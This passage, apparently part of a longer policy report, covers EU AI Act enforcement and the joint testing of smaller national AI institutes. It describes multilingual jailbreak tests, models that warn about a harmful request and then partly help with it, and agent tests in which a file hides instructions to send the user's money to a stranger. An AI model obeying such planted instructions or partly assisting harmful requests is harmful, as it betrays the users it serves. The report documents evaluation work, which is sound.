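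Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because both happened during testing. Under a broad reading of the exemption, developers would have to prevent released models from attacking strangers but not unreleased ones, which could do the same damage. The Commission can at least ask what the incidents reveal about models already on the market, and its later questions seem to do so. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked in November, about four months after the Hugging Face attack, how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

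Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. It has not announced any such step or any fine. According to a timeline in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 10 September. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos before August, while the Commission still could not compel developers to provide it, so at least part of the best-known European testing of frontier models began voluntarily.

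### Chinese developers

The Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that this rule still applies. The Associated Press named DeepSeek among the companies the office would monitor. The Commission has not named the recipients of its August requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included a Chinese developer.

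For a large enough Chinese model, the office could demand facts that American and British testers can only estimate, such as how much computing power the training took. But many open-weight models may not face the stricter duties. Training DeepSeek V3, for example, took about a third of the operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If DeepSeek released a new model trained with that much computing power under a free and open licence, it would need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, unless the Commission decided that the model posed a systemic risk.

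Enforcement is harder. The Commission could order a Chinese company to close its online service to European users, but it could not recall weights that people have already downloaded. A fine is a much stronger threat to a company with European customers and assets, such as Alibaba, than to a small laboratory that gives its models away. Such a laboratory might ignore a request, and the Commission would then get no information about its models.

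### Legal power and technical skill

Supporters of compulsory access can argue that, unlike voluntary access, it stops companies from lawfully withdrawing when testing becomes inconvenient. It also lets the office question companies that refused to sign the code and ask how developers use AI internally. The law may improve voluntary cooperation too. Companies in close contact with the office avoided some of the formal requests in August, which gives them a reason to keep talking to it.

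The law doesn't stop the US government from restricting the office's access, though. If the US again restricted foreigners' use of a model, as it did in June 2026, the developer could face a US penalty for giving European testers access and an EU fine for refusing.

Sceptics reply that the office will collect documents it cannot check. A fine for misleading answers deters a company only if it expects the office to notice. Even writing a demand for access takes skill, because the Commission must decide which parts of the model it needs, at what speed and for how long. A skilled team working through the developer's servers may learn more than a weak team with the model's full weights.

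The record since August mostly supports the sceptics on testing. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the office's first choice even now. These are a reasonable way to get candid answers, but preferring them makes the office more like the American and British bodies than its powers suggest. Sceptics who dismiss documents altogether go too far, because an honest count of incidents or a description of how a laboratory stores its weights is useful information that neither the US centre nor the UK institute can demand.

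In November three non-profit groups, with two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market bans. They also asked for the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results. This capacity is the more urgent need, because evaluators who cannot draw out a model's full capabilities could wrongly reassure the public that it is safe. The office could build that skill on open-weight models without using its legal powers.

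## Smaller national institutes and shared testing

Most governments that test AI have neither the UK institute's budget nor the European Union's legal powers. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and Australia have each set up a small institute inside an existing ministry, agency or university. None can examine every new model alone, so they share some of the work through an international network.

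### Budgets, staff and host bodies

Canada publishes the clearest budget. Its AI Safety Institute began in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's ministerial briefing, *Question Period Note* (2025). That is about US$7 million a year, roughly a twelfth of the UK institute's funding. In June 2026 the government promised C$50 million to expand the institute, according to the law firm Blakes. The Prime Minister of Canada's announcement (2026) lists "transparent evaluations of AI models" among the purposes.

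Much of the Canadian money goes to outside researchers. The institute is an office for policy and international work. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funds academics on its behalf, and the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses. By the end of 2025 the two had together started 25 projects. Several, such as those on dialect bias and fake evidence in court, have little to do with frontier models.

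Australia's government set aside A$29.9 million for the country's institute in its National AI Plan of December 2025. Singapore gave its Digital Trust Centre S$50 million in 2022, two years before the centre also became the national AI safety institute, so that sum covers other research too. Separate official budgets for the Japanese and Korean institutes are hard to find, as are headcounts for all five institutes.

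Author lists give a rough idea of how many people each country can spare. The last column below shows how many authors each country had on a 2025 report about AI agents, as estimated in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026).

| Country | Host body | Start | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | February 2024 | 3 |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | May 2024 | 12 |
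| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | November 2024 | 9 |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | November 2024 | 7 |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Announced November 2025 | 14 |

Australia had the most authors before it had an institute. It borrowed researchers from government science bodies, as it had for an earlier exercise that drew on CSIRO's Data61, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

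### What the network shares

The US government hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

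Members mainly share methods. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guide for independent evaluators, which covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, draw out a model's abilities and keep useful logs, as described in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They also share translated test sets and grading instructions. Staff move between institutes less often. The UK and Canada agreed in October 2026 only to explore staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

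Access to a model stays with the institute that negotiated it, and no published report on a joint exercise mentions an unreleased model. The UK and Canada plan to send sensitive reports outside the network, through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that includes only four of the network's ten members. The Canadian institute also advises evaluators to withhold details of weapons tests, hacking tests and jailbreaks from public work.

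### The multilingual exercise of February 2025

The network has published three joint exercises. In the first, a pilot in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The second tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how this second exercise worked.

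The institutes took 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. They translated all or some of them into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore then tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, on the prompts using Moonshot, its free testing software. Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese. A third model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades.

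The human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Scores in every language were within about 10 to 15 points of those in English. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, especially outside English. On privacy, however, scores were lower in English than in other languages, by up to 14 points for one model.

In several languages, the models warned that a request was harmful but then partly helped with it. The AI grader often accepted such answers because of the warning. Its judgments differed from human judgments on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, so an institute that relied on it alone would have misjudged many answers.

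The exercise also showed that an accurately translated prompt can be a bad test. One prompt about intellectual property concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian graders pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping a Canadian copy it would not be wrong.

### The agent exercise of July 2025

The third exercise tested AI agents, and every member except the US took part. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of private information, and the UK led those on hacking.

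| Member | Ran models | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | Main fraud and leak tests, grading guides |
| UK | Yes | Hacking tests, statistics |
| Australia | Yes | Hacking tests, extra measures |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Hacking tests |
| France | Yes | Tasks, variations on the tests, French |
| South Korea | Yes | Variations on the tests, Korean |
| Japan | None recorded | Japanese, checking English grades |
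| Canada | None recorded | Farsi, analysis of hacking transcripts |
| Kenya | None recorded | Ten new fraud tasks, Kiswahili |

Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. The agents used simulated tools.

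The larger agent, built on a closed model, passed 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller open-weight one passed 23%. These pass rates overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent also failed if it could not complete a harmless task, which happened in about 30% of the harmless tasks in English.

The Canadian team found the opposite distortion in Farsi. When the user meant no harm, the smaller agent looked safer in Farsi than in English, probably because it didn't understand Farsi well enough to follow the attacker's hidden instructions. The team expects such agents to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

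With one run of 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way:

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.08

Small differences between languages therefore mean little. The AI graders were also less reliable than people, disagreeing with them on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

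For the hacking tests, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open-weight models on 119 puzzles, with ten attempts at each. They changed one setting at a time, and most changes made little difference. Doubling the 2.5-million-token limit added almost no successes. Seah and colleagues warn that stronger models may behave differently.

The test environment was a bigger problem. On one of the two sets of puzzles, a keyword search found signs of technical faults, such as missing files, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One puzzle named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The report is also inconsistent about which model was hurt by more random output, naming Model E in its analysis but Model F in its list of key findings. Seah and colleagues present the exercise as a study of methods, and it is much more useful for that than as a safety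 ranking.

### What Inspect saves a small team

An institute starting from nothing would have to write software that connects to each model, gives it tools, isolates it from real networks, records its actions and grades the result. Inspect, the UK institute's free software, does most of this. It also gives models and tests a common format, so a team running 20 tests on ten models needs about 30 connections, one for each test and each model, rather than the 200 it might need otherwise.

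The hacking tests used Inspect's standard format for messages and tool calls. For one of the two sets of puzzles, the institutes also used code that the US centre had published, although the US did not take part. Institutes can keep using published tools even when a member loses interest in joint work.

Computing was fairly cheap too. The most that one model could use on all the puzzles at one setting was

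119 × 10 × 2.5 million ≈ 3 billion tokens

At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, 3 billion tokens cost $3,000. Even a small institute can afford this for open-weight models. It is harder to find an engineer who will read the transcripts and notice, for example, that a puzzle refers to the wrong file.

Shared software can also spread mistakes. If three institutes run the same faulty test, they get the same wrong result, and their agreement looks like confirmation. In the pilot exercise, the institutes used both Moonshot and Inspect, according to Singapore AISI. They aimed to make the two systems work together better, but using both can also expose faults in either.

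### Specialities and access to unreleased models

The smaller institutes contribute most where the large ones lack knowledge. Singapore has led the work on languages and studies how to test complete AI products as well as the models inside them. Canada and Australia lead the network's research on AI-generated images, sound and text that could deceive people. France has advised evaluators with few resources to ask first which decision a test will inform, and to start with quick tests. South Korea works on attacks that combine text with other media and presented this work at its first joint workshop with Japan in October 2026, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026).

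No public evidence shows that any of the five has its own regular access to unreleased frontier models. Canada has come closest to a relationship with a leading developer, but this followed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had earlier banned the shooter from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but had not alerted the police. In March 2026 Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said he would ask the institute to examine OpenAI's model, CKOM reported. In April he said the institute had gained access to all of the company's "protocols", according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Protocols for handling dangerous users matter to public safety, but reviewing them does not involve testing unreleased models.

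Canada's institute also has a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian developer, on research and testing. Access to Cohere's models would give the institute's staff useful practice, though Cohere does not make the most capable models. Japan also wants closer cooperation with AI developers, according to *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, a June 2026 Japan Herald article on a draft government plan.

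### Can pooling replace national capacity?

The case for pooling the tests themselves is strong. Governments gain nothing by each building the same hacking puzzle, and no single institute has native speakers of every language. A former State Department official argues in Just Security that close partners should regularly assess Chinese models together, as the US and UK did with Kimi K3. He would also include evaluators from outside the network, such as India's and Taiwan's. Results from several countries would be harder for Beijing to dismiss as American protectionism.

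A member can contribute a great deal without learning to run an evaluation. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks, and Singapore ran them and supplied the grading method. Canada is a rich country, so poverty does not fully explain the pattern. The published reports don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose this role, and may leave out some of the work. Still, if Singapore stopped running the tests, Kenya might not be able to repeat the ones it wrote.

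Relying on the US and UK for news of unreleased models is even riskier. The US export controls of June 2026 also cut Canadians off from Fable until July, according to Riehl (2026), in *Canadians can once again access Anthropic’s Fable after US lifts ban*. In September, Anthropic left the UK institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time, when it tested Mythos 5.1, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A partner that depended on British findings would then have had none on that model.

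Developers also have reason to limit how many institutes they give access to. Each additional institute needs its own legal agreement and is another place secrets could leak from, and a fourth institute running the same tests as the first three would add little benefit.

The US centre dropped the word "safety" from its name in June 2025 and did not join the exercise published in July. The network followed in December by dropping the word from its own name. Members say they have concentrated on the science of measurement, which governments and businesses need whatever their policies. The network's guide, NAAIMES (2026), makes this argument in terms of trusted adoption. The defence is reasonable, since a change of name does not affect the results of a hacking test. But better measurement does not determine which results should stop a release, and members now pursue that question outside the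 network. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations in September 2026. In November Canada joined other countries and developers including Anthropic and OpenAI in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, argues that countries with different rules can still agree on evaluation and incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). The joint exercises support his claim about evaluation, at least for models that anyone can download, but they provide no evidence that a developer would let ten governments test an unreleased model.

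Pooling therefore works as a supplement to a national team that can run its own tests. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one part. This would add little cost for open-weight models, and each country would keep a few people who could repeat the work if a larger partner withdrew.
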